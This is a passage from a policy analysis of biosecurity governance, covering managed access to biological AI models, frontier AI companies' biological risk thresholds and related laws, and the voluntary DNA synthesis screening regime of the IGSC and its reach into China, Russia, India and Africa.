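NTI convenes the AIxBio Global Forum, an international group on AI and biology. It has promoted "managed access", in which developers decide who may use a model and how. NTI's January 2026 framework, by Carter and Butchello, sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk. Developers would openly release only the tools in the lowest level. Users of the other tools would have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter checks as the risk increases.

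The framework also offers an option between full release and secrecy. A developer can keep the model on its own computers and let people send it requests through an online interface. This lets the developer watch how people use the model and keep its safeguards in place, so the framework allows the developer to apply looser checks than it would need before releasing the weights. Carter and Butchello argue that such access, with proper oversight, can also make a tool available to more people. For example, a scientist at a small institution without powerful computers might find an online service easier to use than a download.

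Companies were already doing something similar. Google DeepMind offers anyone online access to a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but lets only noncommercial users download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 in the same way and has released a smaller version openly for academic research. A company that plans to charge for a model has commercial reasons to keep control of it. An academic group usually gains more from releasing everything, because other scientists can then test, cite and build on its work.

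The available counts suggest that open release is more common than restricted access. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI reported that only about 3% of roughly 370 biological AI models had any safeguards. An analysis by RAND Europe and its partners from the same year identified 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, 61.5% of the tools that the analysts judged potentially dangerous were fully open source, and there was no link between how dangerous a tool was and how freely people could get it. This last finding matters most for managed access, which is supposed to make more dangerous tools harder to get. The analysts assessed only 57 tools in detail, so the 61.5% figure must be based on a small group. Both counts predate NTI's framework, and no newer count shows whether it has changed anything.

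Wittmann doubts that the model is the right place for safeguards. He points out in the podcast that a developer can look at a picture and decide that a model should not produce it, but cannot do this with a protein, because the same design ability serves good and bad purposes. He would rather put the controls elsewhere in the system, with DNA screening as one of several barriers. Chan and colleagues partly agree, noting that biological models process sequences instead of conversations, so developers can't easily train them to refuse harmful requests. But they therefore conclude that controlling access matters more, since it doesn't require the model to detect harmful intent. Their conclusion seems better, at least for the few tools that would help most with making a weapon.

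Another proposal is to control the data before anyone trains a model on it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares NTI's framework with a plan of this kind published in *Science*. It is unclear how much data the controls would have to cover. Jaime Yassif of NTI asks whether restricting data on human pathogens would be enough, or whether developers could learn the same things from broader collections.

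Private groups cannot do much about this alone, because much of the world's genetic data is in public databases, including GenBank, which the US government runs. EBRC (2026), a private group, has therefore asked Congress to set up a pilot program for managed access to biological data, and the White House to write a single agreement for people who use such data.

### The AI companies' thresholds

General-purpose AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude raise a different concern because they can explain biology to people who lack training. In 2023, their developers began to publish thresholds, each describing a dangerous ability and the safeguards the company will add once a model has it.

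Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its main biological threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain a biological weapon. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. In the current version, a model reaches the "High" level if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and "Critical" if it could help an expert create a dangerous new one.

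Both companies have acted on these thresholds. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High", also as a precaution. In each case the company wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, and made the decision.

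Governments were close behind, as these dates show:

| Date | Step | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | President Biden's order on AI, with reporting duties for developers | Binding until January 2025 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Voluntary |
| March 2024 | Protein designers' commitments | Voluntary |
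| August 2025 | EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Binding, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| January 2026 | California's frontier-AI law, SB 53 | Binding |
| January 2027 | New York's frontier-AI law, the RAISE Act | Binding |

The European duties came about 23 months after Anthropic's policy. The DNA companies announced their protocol in 2009, but no American or European statute yet requires screening across the market. The AI laws probably came faster because biological weapons were only one of the dangers that worried legislators, and a law on powerful AI in general had many more supporters.

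The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do this and lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that every signatory must consider. Signing is optional, but the Act's duties apply either way. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

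California's law makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to address catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A company that breaks its own framework can face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

These laws mostly codify the practice of having a framework and let the companies set the thresholds. HHS did much the same with DNA screening in 2010. Unlike then, a company can now be penalized in California for breaking a promise it has published.

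### A pledge withdrawn

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. The company dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

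Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others kept going, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The argument has some merit, since a single company cannot slow down an industry. But every competitor could say the same, and if they all did, none would pause. The new version also releases the company from its promise when competition is close, which is when the promise mattered most. DNA providers faced a milder form of this problem because screening an order costs them little, while an AI company that pauses could lose its position in the market.

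Governments also reverse themselves, and Trump withdrew Biden's order on AI just as abruptly. A law can make it somewhat harder for companies to change course. California's AI law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic changed its policy. It requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't stop the company from weakening the framework.

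### The models that the new laws miss

The new laws largely do not cover specialized biological models, because they define powerful AI by the computation used to train it. The EU presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying a model's parameters by its units of training data and then by six. By this estimate, the largest version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and about nine trillion base pairs of DNA as training data, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the Californian one.

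Biden's order had dealt with this problem by setting a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Their developers had to report safety tests to the government if training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. The order came about four months before the protein designers published their commitments. Evo 2 would have been well above the threshold, but Trump withdrew the order in January 2025, a month before the model was released.

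## What can a private coalition do about a company that ignores its rules?

Where no law applies, as with privately funded DNA orders and most biological AI models, a coalition depends on companies choosing to follow its rules. It cannot fine a company or shut it down, but it can withhold or end membership, publicize bad conduct, and encourage buyers, funders and insurers to favor companies that comply. The IGSC has had 17 years to use these sanctions, so the DNA trade again offers the best evidence of whether they work.

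### Sanctions that coalitions rarely use

The IGSC can turn away an applicant that fails its entry test, but that company can still sell DNA, and it can follow the protocol without joining. Berman explains that companies earning more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis join as voting members. Smaller companies, nonprofits and academic institutions join without a vote, so they have less influence to lose.

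Expelling a member would be a stronger step. The IGSC has been a nonprofit US corporation since April 2015, according to *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives* (2017), so it presumably has rules for removing a member. But there appears to be no public record of an expulsion. Berman names none, and describes members as complying because of peer pressure and concern for their reputations. The consortium may have persuaded a member to leave quietly, and outsiders might not know.

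An expelled company would lose fairly little. The IGSC offers the protocol, a shared database of regulated pathogens, a form for reporting suspicious orders and monthly meetings (Diggans 2025, *Protecting DNA Data Storage*). Anyone can follow the protocol, and free software does some of the same work as the database. The company could no longer call itself a member, but this matters only if customers ask.

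Expelling a company would also hurt the IGSC, because the company would no longer be bound by its promise to screen. If the company were large, the IGSC could no longer claim to represent as much of the industry.

The IGSC would first need evidence that a member was ignoring its rules, but it doesn't retest members after they join. NSCEB (2024), a US commission on biotechnology, wanted assurance that all organizations, "even those in the IGSC", screen effectively. Independent tests have since found that screening across the industry, including among some IGSC members, is too uneven to reliably stop a determined buyer.

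Publicity can work, as it probably did in 2006 when the Guardian's smallpox story embarrassed a whole industry. Naming a single company is riskier because, although careful customers might leave it, an attacker would learn where to place an order. The Institute for Progress guide gives this as one reason several tests of providers remain unpublished. The people with the best evidence against a company therefore have good reason not to publish it, though they can still approach the company or a government privately.

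Buyers have more power because they can buy elsewhere. The protein designers who signed the 2024 commitments promised to buy only from companies that screen. Berman adds that iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, requires its teams to screen and document any AI-generated DNA sequences they order. These groups probably account for a small part of the market, and nobody has reported that a provider lost a sale because of these pledges.

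California came close to giving IGSC membership a commercial value. As EBRC described it in April 2022, Assembly Bill 1963 would have required California State University campuses to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines only from IGSC members. A company expelled from the consortium would have lost those customers. The law the governor signed four months later only asked the universities to consider the consortium's criteria.

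The US government has the most influence of any funder. Berman cites estimates that federally funded organizations make up roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA, though these estimates don't show how much of the DNA federal grants pay for. A charitable foundation could attach a similar condition to its own grants, but no foundation funds as much research as the federal government does.

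Insurers could in principle charge more to cover a provider that doesn't screen, but no insurer is known to do this. Insurers base their prices on the claims they expect, and there has been no known attack with synthetic DNA. Berman also points out that the damage from a catastrophe would far exceed what most companies in the supply chain own. A company that would go bankrupt with or without more insurance has little reason to buy it, or to screen more carefully for fear of a lawsuit.

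### Why a company might skip screening

In July 2026, Jason Gammack, chief executive of the synthetic DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, called the IGSC's arrangement useful but "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a provider that skips it may win the order. Gammack thinks some company will eventually decide the money matters more, and he wants audits and real consequences for those that do.

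Gammack's company already screens, so it would benefit if its competitors had to. But his account of the incentives fits what others in the field report. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) also says that companies that screen may struggle to compete on cost with those that don't.

The problem has probably grown as DNA has become cheaper. Human reviewers' time has not become cheaper, so review takes up a growing share of the price.

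The Institute for Progress guide puts a typical gene-length order at $70 to $210, so a $14.04 human check would cost 7% to 20% of the price of a customer's first order. If DNA prices halved and the reviewer's pay stayed the same, it would cost 13% to 40%. These percentages overstate the cost for regular customers, because a company doesn't need to investigate them from scratch each time. They may understate it for a flagged order, which needs more work.

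The 2010 argument that a company gains hardly any price advantage by skipping screening is weaker now that each order costs less.

Companies also compete on speed. In many parts of the world, a laboratory can receive short strands within 24 hours and gene-length DNA in about a week, according to EBRC's 2025 workshop report, so a few days of questions is a noticeable delay. Beal and Alexanian write that some customers prefer a quick sale with minimal review. A provider that is cautious about an ambiguous sequence may lose a legitimate researcher to one that asks fewer questions.

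The provider pays for screening, but almost all of the savings from avoided pandemic damage go to others. According to a British analysis cited in the Institute for Progress guide, every £1 spent on mandatory screening would save society £3.50 in such damage.

A company still can't safely stop screening. Beal and Alexanian write that providers in more than 50 countries need to screen to comply with export controls. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the United States it is also illegal to supply certain dangerous sequences to unauthorized people, whoever pays for the order. A company that wants to save money is therefore more likely to do the legal minimum and cut back on expensive human review than to stop screening. A coalition would find such cutbacks harder to notice than an open refusal.

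### What the 80 percent figure measures

In the IGSC's founding announcement of November 2009, five companies said, according to Bionity, that they represented about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This figure is the source of the usual reassurance that companies outside the IGSC don't matter much because its members hold about 80% of the market.

The IGSC's claimed share of world gene synthesis capacity has barely changed from the roughly 80% that its five founders claimed on the first day. A 2018 IGSC release carried by SynBioBeta nevertheless said the consortium "has grown to represent" about 80%. EBRC repeated the figure in 2022, when there were 23 members, and Berman repeated it in 2026 for 36 members.

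The share could have stayed the same if new members joined about as fast as outside companies grew, but it seems more likely that people have kept repeating the 2009 estimate without measuring again. EBRC described the number as the IGSC's own suggestion and noted that nobody knew what percentage of commercial DNA was screened.

The figure has also shifted from a share of capacity, meaning the amount of DNA that companies could make, to a share of the market, which normally refers to what they sell. The day after the 2009 announcement, European Biotechnology Science and Industry News was already calling it a share of the synthetic DNA market, as Berman does now. A company with a large factory and few orders would have a larger share of capacity than of sales.

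Neither measure shows how many companies screen. The IGSC has 36 to 40 members, depending on the count. Some of them make benchtop machines instead of gene-length DNA, so members are at most 18% to 20% of the roughly 200 companies that make such DNA. They could still hold four-fifths of the world's capacity. The proportion of companies that screen is probably higher than the IGSC's share, because companies outside the consortium can screen too.

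Suppose ten companies fill 1,000 DNA orders a year. Two large companies fill 800 and screen all of them, while eight small companies fill the other 200 without screening. Although 80% of orders are screened, a buyer with bad intentions needs to find only one of the eight companies that don't screen.

Suppose that eight of the ten companies screen, their screening never fails, and the buyer can't tell which companies they are. His first attempt has a four-in-five chance of being refused. But if a refusal has no consequences, he can keep trying other companies, and he will reach one that doesn't screen by his ninth attempt at the latest. If the first company to refuse him alerts the police, he may not get a second attempt.

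The number of companies that screen orders matters more than their share of sales, at least against a buyer who is willing to shop around. A coalition can ask its members to refuse an order, but it needs help from the police or other companies for a refusal to have any consequences.

### Making compliance cheaper and easier to prove

The best evidence for voluntary rules is still Carter and Friedman's 2015 finding that companies widely followed the HHS guidance. It shows that companies don't always give in to the temptation to skip screening. But the finding is more than a decade old, and DNA has become cheaper since. Beal and Alexanian now describe screening practices as "highly uneven", and Berman considers it unclear whether most American providers comply. The old finding and the newer doubts could both be right, because a company can follow the broad outline of the guidance and still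 screen badly.

IBBIS and SecureDNA offer free software for checking sequences, and the Institute for Progress guide argues that no provider in 2026 can credibly claim that these checks are too expensive or technically infeasible. That conclusion is reasonable, but checking customers costs more than checking sequences. IBBIS has published flowcharts to help providers decide whether a customer is legitimate, though Seltzer and colleagues point out that the flowcharts share the ambiguities of the official guidance they are based on.

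AI could make customer checks much cheaper. An AI-assisted check would cost $1.18 per customer, or 0.6% to 1.7% of the price of a typical gene-length order. The guide also proposes a shared credential, so that a researcher could prove her legitimacy once and use the result with several providers. Cheaper checks would weaken the incentive to defect, but some incentive would remain as long as skipping them is free.

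Certification would make it easier to tell a careful company from a careless one. Beal and Alexanian compare it to the marks outside organizations give safe electrical products and green buildings. IBBIS and SecureDNA have been running pilot projects in which providers test their systems against sequences NIST developed with industry. Later schemes would also audit how companies check their customers.

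A fair test needs an agreed standard. A coalition can hardly punish a company for selling a gene if experts disagree about whether it is dangerous. Beal and Alexanian propose leaving disputed sequences out of the test, so a company could fail only on cases where the field agrees. This would protect responsible providers, but it leaves the hardest orders to each company's judgment. Alexanian and colleagues report that makers of screening tools expect to be held to the SBRC's definitions and have updated their systems to match.

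The companies that most need testing are the least likely to volunteer for certification. Berman warns that a superficial standard could create a false sense of security. Certification puts more pressure on companies when buyers require it, as federally funded researchers will have to from October 2027. A private coalition could ask other large buyers, such as drug companies, to adopt the same rule.

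For purchasing rules to work, buyers also need a way to find suppliers that comply. EBRC's workshop report called a public list critical, but such a list also helps attackers. One compromise might be to let verified institutions consult the list privately, although thousands of university purchasing staff would be unlikely to keep it secret for long.

### Telling other companies about a refused customer

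When a provider refuses a suspicious order, the customer can try another provider, which may not know about the refusal. In 2004, George Church proposed a clearinghouse to catch such customers, along with those who split an order among several companies. The industry still doesn't have one in operation, though the Institute for Progress guide reports that early efforts to build one have begun.

IGSC members can discuss "concerning experiences" at their monthly meetings, according to Diggans. But Seltzer and colleagues at MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, point out that industry groups often lack a system for exchanging the details that would reveal a pattern, such as a customer's proprietary sequences, information about who placed the order, and descriptions of possibly illegal conduct.

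Companies have legal reasons to be careful with such details:

- **Antitrust.** The law limits what competitors may agree on. Companies that pool their customer data and jointly decide whom to refuse could face a claim that they are organizing a boycott.
- **Privacy.** Customers often treat their sequences as trade secrets, and data protection laws can restrict the sharing of personal information, especially across borders.
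- **Liability.** A researcher whom a company wrongly reports as suspicious might sue. A company that admits to having filled a dangerous order might also expose itself to penalties.

Seltzer and colleagues propose a "safe harbor" network, which would protect participants from liability or penalties when they share information under agreed conditions. Providers would send it order sequences and customer information, and analysts would look for divided orders and customers who go from company to company after being refused. The network could then alert its members. It would collect as little data as possible and use technical privacy protections. SecureDNA's scrambled codes suggest that such a network could compare orders without exposing every customer's design.

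The data would also help show how often suspicious orders occur and which commonly ordered sequences some providers flag and others ignore. Nobody outside the companies knows either of these things. Groups such as the SBRC could use this information to decide which disputed sequences to study first.

The proposal is modeled on ASIAS, a network through which American aviation companies share safety data so that analysts can find hazards that no single company would see. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. An airline mostly reports problems with its own operations, while a DNA company would report on its customers, who may object. Airlines can also learn from a steady supply of minor incidents, but real attempts to misuse synthetic DNA seem to be very rare, so most alerts would probably concern honest researchers.

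Companies in a private coalition could sign contracts about how they will use one another's data, but only a government can exempt them from antitrust or privacy law. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that officials convene government and industry to develop a way to share data about potentially malicious customers. According to Seltzer and colleagues, the Senate's screening bill would go further by requiring screening across providers to detect orders split among them. For now, under the November 2026 policy, reports of flagged orders go to the authorities, who may or may not warn other companies.

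Participation would also have to be high. A voluntary network would need to offer companies enough benefit to justify the effort, but a company that skips screening would have few refusals to report and little reason to join. The network would still help when a customer approached a careful provider first, because investigators could act before the customer reached a careless one.

### The targets for 2030

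The Institute for Progress's June 2026 guide, *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, defines success by 2030. More than 80% of the companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and without much delay.

The 80% here is a share of companies, so the IGSC's claim to 80% of capacity doesn't mean the industry has reached it. According to the guide, nothing special happens at exactly 80%. Coverage of 75% would be much safer than 30%, and 85% would be safer still.

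The guide doesn't state whether its 90% target refers to all providers or only to those that screen. If it refers only to those that screen, then meeting both numerical targets exactly would mean that 72% of companies could catch a dangerous order. This would be a large improvement on present practice, but an attacker who faced no consequences after a refusal could still try the many companies that couldn't.

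Private coalitions are far from the target of covering 80% of the world's providers, which would mean about 160 companies even if only gene-length providers were counted. Beal and Alexanian expect active IGSC members and the 19 organizations that publicly attested to the 2024 framework to adopt a common standard fairly early, if they see a commercial advantage in it. Even if the two groups did not overlap, they would total fewer than 60 organizations. There may be up to five times as many makers of short strands as gene-length providers, and including them would raise the number of companies needed considerably.

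Beal and Alexanian think a later group of companies will comply once a credible regulation exists, because these companies are willing to screen but have other priorities. They expect the last group to change only when a government fines some of those companies or cancels their licenses. The guide similarly concludes that voluntary adoption "won't deliver real security". Both sources favor stronger rules, but their reasoning fits the record of a consortium that has no known expulsions and has struggled to find out which members screen well.

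Laws in the United States and the European Union would not be enough to reach the target either. The two together have only 36% of the world's gene-length providers, below the 50–60% at which rapid gains begin in the guide's model. The rest would have to come from companies elsewhere, above all in China.

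## How far do private norms reach into China and Russia?

The target of having more than 80% of DNA providers screen their orders cannot be met without China. A third of the world's providers of gene-length DNA are there, so if every provider elsewhere screened, only about 67% of providers would be screening. Meeting the target would also require about four in ten Chinese providers to screen. Russia has fewer providers, and the main studies of screening barely mention them.

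### How much of the industry is Chinese

ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA providers at about 34%. The closest figure in another source is 33%, from the Institute for Progress guide, which counts only companies that make gene-length DNA. ChinaTalk draws on the guide for other points, so the two figures may well come from the same source.

A broader count gives China a smaller share. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026) uses IBBIS's 2025 map of the world's DNA companies to count those that make custom DNA or RNA, apparently including short strands. It counts 111 in the United States, 77 in China and 31 in India, and puts India's share at about 9%, which implies a world total of roughly 340.

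| What is counted | China | United States | World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gene-length providers (Institute for Progress) | About 66 (33%) | About 50 (25%) | About 200 |
| Makers of any custom DNA or RNA (Namdeo and Ameneiros) | 77 (about 22%) | 111 (about 32%) | About 340 |

The two counts are compatible if most Chinese companies make whole genes while many American ones sell only short strands. The compilers may also have searched in different ways. On the broader count, coverage without China could reach at most about 78%, still just short of the target.

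Both are counts of companies, so they can't show how much of the world's DNA comes from China.

### The Chinese companies in the IGSC

Private screening rules reached China early. In the same month of 2009, Generay Biotech of Shanghai adopted the German industry code and GenScript helped found the IGSC. GenScript is only partly a Chinese company. It started in New Jersey in 2002, does much of its manufacturing in Nanjing and lists its shares in Hong Kong. BGI, which is more clearly Chinese, joined the IGSC in 2017 through its subsidiary BGI Bio-Solutions, according to ChinaTalk. Tsingke Biotech has also joined.

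These companies have made the same promises as the American members, including a promise to screen every gene order and the customer who placed it. Mehta and Hopkins add that BGI and Tsingke attest to their screening, and take this as a sign that industry standards can produce agreement even where the two governments distrust each other.

That seems right, but three companies are less than 5% of China's gene-length providers. They are large, so they probably fill a much bigger share of orders, though a buyer willing to shop around could still try the other sixty or so.

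IGSC membership is also weak evidence that a company screens well, in China or anywhere else. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which researchers ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza genome for a fictitious organization that had no laboratory. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped the pieces, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members. The Institute for Progress calls the study's methods hotly debated, but reports that several unpublished tests support the general conclusion. The IGSC does not retest its members, so outsiders have to rely on BGI's word about its screening, much as they do with an American member.

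### What Chinese law requires

China has no national rule that makes companies screen DNA orders, according to ChinaTalk. Mehta and Hopkins call China the largest market without even national guidance, which the United States has had since 2010.

China's nearest thing to a legal basis for DNA synthesis screening is its Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021 and covers epidemics, laboratory safety and biotechnology research. According to ChinaTalk, a few of its sections could plausibly be read as calling for screening. A ministry might one day use them to justify a regulation. For now they give DNA companies little guidance, because a general duty to manage biological risk doesn't specify which sequences to check or what to ask customers.

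The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, also from 2021, are even further from a screening rule. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an international network of science academies wrote them as principles for scientists' codes of conduct. They are voluntary and cover topics such as training, responsible research and the role of institutions, so a university could adopt every principle and still buy DNA from a company that never screens.

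ChinaTalk is nevertheless optimistic about a Chinese rule. Chinese researchers raise the subject more often than they used to, and Chinese companies and experts have worked with IBBIS. The leadership also has an obvious interest in preventing another pandemic that starts in China. ChinaTalk adds that customer checks would be easier in China because it already has something close to identity verification for most of its population.

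This last argument is weaker than it looks. An identity system would stop a customer from ordering under an invented name, but it can't confirm that she has a good reason to want a piece of a dangerous virus, and confirming that is the expensive part of a customer check. The system would also be of little use for customers abroad, and GenScript and BGI have many of them.

### Biological safeguards in Chinese AI models

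ChinaTalk reports that leading Chinese models perform about as well as Western ones on tests of biological knowledge that could be misused, but their safeguards are significantly less effective. This account is secondhand, so it is better evidence of a general gap in safeguards than of how any particular model behaves.

Many Chinese developers also release their models' weights. Even a Chinese company that matched American safeguards would lose control of those safeguards once it released the weights. The gap between Chinese and American models therefore comes partly from business strategy, and a promise to train models more carefully would only partly close it.

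ChinaTalk concludes that China has even more reason than the United States to screen DNA orders, because it has less control over what people can learn from the models. The point is fair, but a Chinese screening rule would cover only DNA made in China. Someone in another country can download a Chinese model and order DNA from a local supplier, so the safety of open-weight models depends on screening wherever people can download them.

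### How little is established about Russia

Mehta and Hopkins list the foreign governments that have issued or proposed screening policies and explain why China and India have none, but they do not discuss Russian DNA companies. *Compounding asymmetries* sorts jurisdictions by how far they have adopted screening and does not name Russia. The Institute for Progress describes the IGSC's members as coming from the United States, Europe, Britain and China, but this is not a membership list and does not rule out a Russian member.

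India ranks third in the world on the IBBIS map, with 31 companies. Russia can therefore have no more than 31, or about 9% of the total, and it could have far fewer.

Russia has had a federal law on biological safety since December 2020. None of these studies examines the law or counts it as a screening requirement. A foreign observer would have no easy way to know whether Russian companies screen, so it would be unwise to conclude that they don't.

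Russian law and Western sanctions both hinder contact between Russian companies and Western groups such as the IGSC, an American corporation. Since 2015, Russian prosecutors have been able to ban foreign organizations as "undesirable", and anyone who takes part in a banned organization's work risks prosecution. A Russian company would have to consider that risk before joining any Western group, even one that isn't banned. Western sanctions since 2022 have also made ordinary trade and payments harder, so a Russian provider probably has few American customers to lose.

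Some of the concern about Russia is also about a state weapons program. Mehta and Hopkins note that American intelligence agencies have listed Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as biological weapons threats in every annual assessment since 2022. Screening DNA orders guards against individuals and small groups, but it would do little against a state program even if every company in the country took part, because a government could make the DNA in its own laboratories.

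### Access to American customers

Mehta and Hopkins think the United States can spread screening abroad without persuading any foreign government. A provider in Nanjing or Berlin has to meet American rules if it wants to sell to federally funded American researchers, so market access partly replaces diplomacy.

By one estimate, American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and North American customers as a whole buy 40–55%. If so, American regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. This is more than the American share because some companies would begin screening for their American customers and then screen everyone.

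The estimate is based on a commercial market report about short strands, and other figures differ. AEI, for example, writes that the United States "controls 55% of the global market". "Controls" could refer to what American companies sell rather than what American customers buy, and only purchases give Washington leverage over a foreign seller.

The current policy also covers only some of those purchases, because it binds only buyers with federal life-science money. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that the government funds 75% of American life-science research. If that share held for DNA purchases, the policy would directly cover 22–30% of the world's purchases. That range is probably too high, since drug companies buy a lot of DNA with their own money. A law like the Senate's screening bill, which covers all sales to American customers, would come closer to the 30–40%.

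王方 reports that Gigi Gronvall objects that the policy applies only inside the United States. She is right about the law, but whether the policy matters abroad depends on what each foreign company stands to lose.

Suppose a provider has 2,000 customers and sells $1 million of DNA a year, including $20,000 (2%) to American laboratories with federal grants. The Institute for Progress puts the cost of a human check at $14.04, so investigating every customer once would cost about $28,000, more than the revenue at stake. AI-assisted checks, at $1.18 each, would cost about $2,400 in total, which might be worth paying. If those laboratories bought 30% of the company's DNA, either price would be easy to justify.

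The same provider could spend less by investigating only its American customers. If they were 2% of its customers, this would cost less than $600 even with human reviewers. The provider would keep its American sales without making anyone else safer. The claim about half of the world's orders depends on suppliers choosing to screen everyone, which the November 2026 policy doesn't require.

A company that sells only in its home market gains nothing by following American rules. Many of the sixty or so Chinese providers of gene-length DNA outside the IGSC may be in this position, though nobody has published figures on their exports. The best documented example of American rules influencing a foreign company is still the German provider that upgraded its screening. Germany is an easy case because it is an ally with close scientific ties to the United States.

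Sellers can move, and ChinaTalk warns that an American regime on its own would also leave customers free to order from more permissive countries. Federally funded researchers would risk their grants by doing so, but that risk wouldn't deter someone planning an attack without a grant.

### Why the pull on Chinese companies may be weakening

A foreign company has a reason to meet American standards only if meeting them lets it sell. The United States has been making those sales less certain for Chinese biotechnology firms. The Commerce Department restricted exports to several BGI companies in 2020 and 2023. In December 2025 Congress passed a version of the BIOSECURE Act, which bars federal agencies from doing business with "biotechnology companies of concern" and bars the agencies' grant money from going to them. Earlier drafts of the act had named BGI.

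Congress was worried about genetic data and military ties, and DNA screening played little part in the debate. But if BGI cannot sell to federally funded laboratories however well it screens, it has less reason to seek a screening certificate. Companies that expect to be listed next may reason the same way. The United States may have good grounds for excluding a company, but it can't then expect much influence over how that company screens.

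Mehta and Hopkins write that the discovery of an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, run by Chinese nationals, led to calls for tighter measures, especially on providers from China. They also worry that mistrust will discourage people from sharing information about suspicious customers. They think market access avoids part of this problem, since a seller can comply without governments exchanging information. It does not help when a customer splits an order between a Chinese and an American company.

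The new American policy requires screeners to report flagged orders directly to the authorities, which may also conflict with Chinese law. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. If the reporting requirement covers orders that a Chinese supplier processes in China, the supplier might have to choose between keeping its American certificate and obeying Chinese law. NIST has not yet written the reporting procedures, so it could still avoid the conflict, for instance by limiting the requirement to American orders.

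Nearly all the companies that sell screening services are American, according to Mehta and Hopkins, who want the US government to help them sell abroad. Being American could easily count against these companies in China. *PRC Fears Dependence on US-led Core Biotech Tools*, an essay by van der Kley, is about Chinese unease at relying on American technology for basic laboratory work. American security software that reads customers' designs seems likely to cause the same unease.

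The nonprofits have an advantage over Washington here. According to *Compounding asymmetries*, IBBIS hosts its free software in Switzerland so that nobody will see it as one country's tool. SecureDNA, which is also Swiss, has tested its system on DNA made by providers in the United States, Europe and China. A Chinese provider could use either system without becoming an American company's customer, though NIST might not accept the result.

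### Countries that neither side has reached

The norm is also weakly established in many places outside China, though China gets most of the attention. *Compounding asymmetries*, whose co-authors include staff of IBBIS and SecureDNA, reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers can be identified from public information as screening. That figure is a minimum, because some companies screen without advertising it and the 700 include resellers, whose suppliers may screen for them.

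A large industry can develop outside the system, as it has in India. Namdeo and Ameneiros found no Indian member of the IGSC and no requirement to screen orders for domestic use. India controls exports of genetic material that could make a listed pathogen more dangerous, but these controls don't cover sales by Indian companies to Indian customers. American leverage has the same limit, because it also depends on DNA crossing a border.

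Private rules reach some Indian customers through trade. Of the 59 companies Namdeo and Ameneiros identified, 21 resell DNA made by others, often large American firms. An IGSC member may have screened such an order before the DNA reached the reseller, but Namdeo and Ameneiros could not establish whether members' Indian subsidiaries and distributors screen.

Many African laboratories depend on imports in a similar way. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* notes that oversight there often depends on the corporate policies of foreign suppliers, because many African regions have no common rule on imported DNA. In IBBIS interviews across 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by the companies they used. They may not have known about sequence screening, because software does it in the background and a customer with a harmless order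 would notice nothing. Customers are more likely to notice checks on themselves, so the interviews are better evidence that customer checks are rare.

*Compounding asymmetries* argues that screening is mostly absent from political debate in these regions and that hardly anyone opposes it. Companies that screen there have no official guidance and often nobody to report a suspicious order to. If that is correct, lower prices for screening software will help less than a short official document telling companies what to do. Namdeo and Ameneiros propose that India start with incentives and, if voluntary adoption falls short, tie public research money to screening. The United States already uses this funding condition, which has begun to serve as a model even in places American funding doesn't reach.

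Mehta and Hopkins attribute the pattern of national policies partly to informal networks among officials. New Zealand, which has a small market but belongs to these networks, has drafted a screening law. China and India have large markets but weaker diplomatic ties with the United States, and neither has a screening policy. This is some evidence against the hope that trade can replace diplomacy. Trade seems to influence individual exporters, while governments are more likely to act when their officials talk to one another. Mehta and Hopkins suggest two trade forums in which members could recognize each other's certificates, one with the EU and one with Indo-Pacific partners, but neither includes China or Russia.

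### Talks between governments

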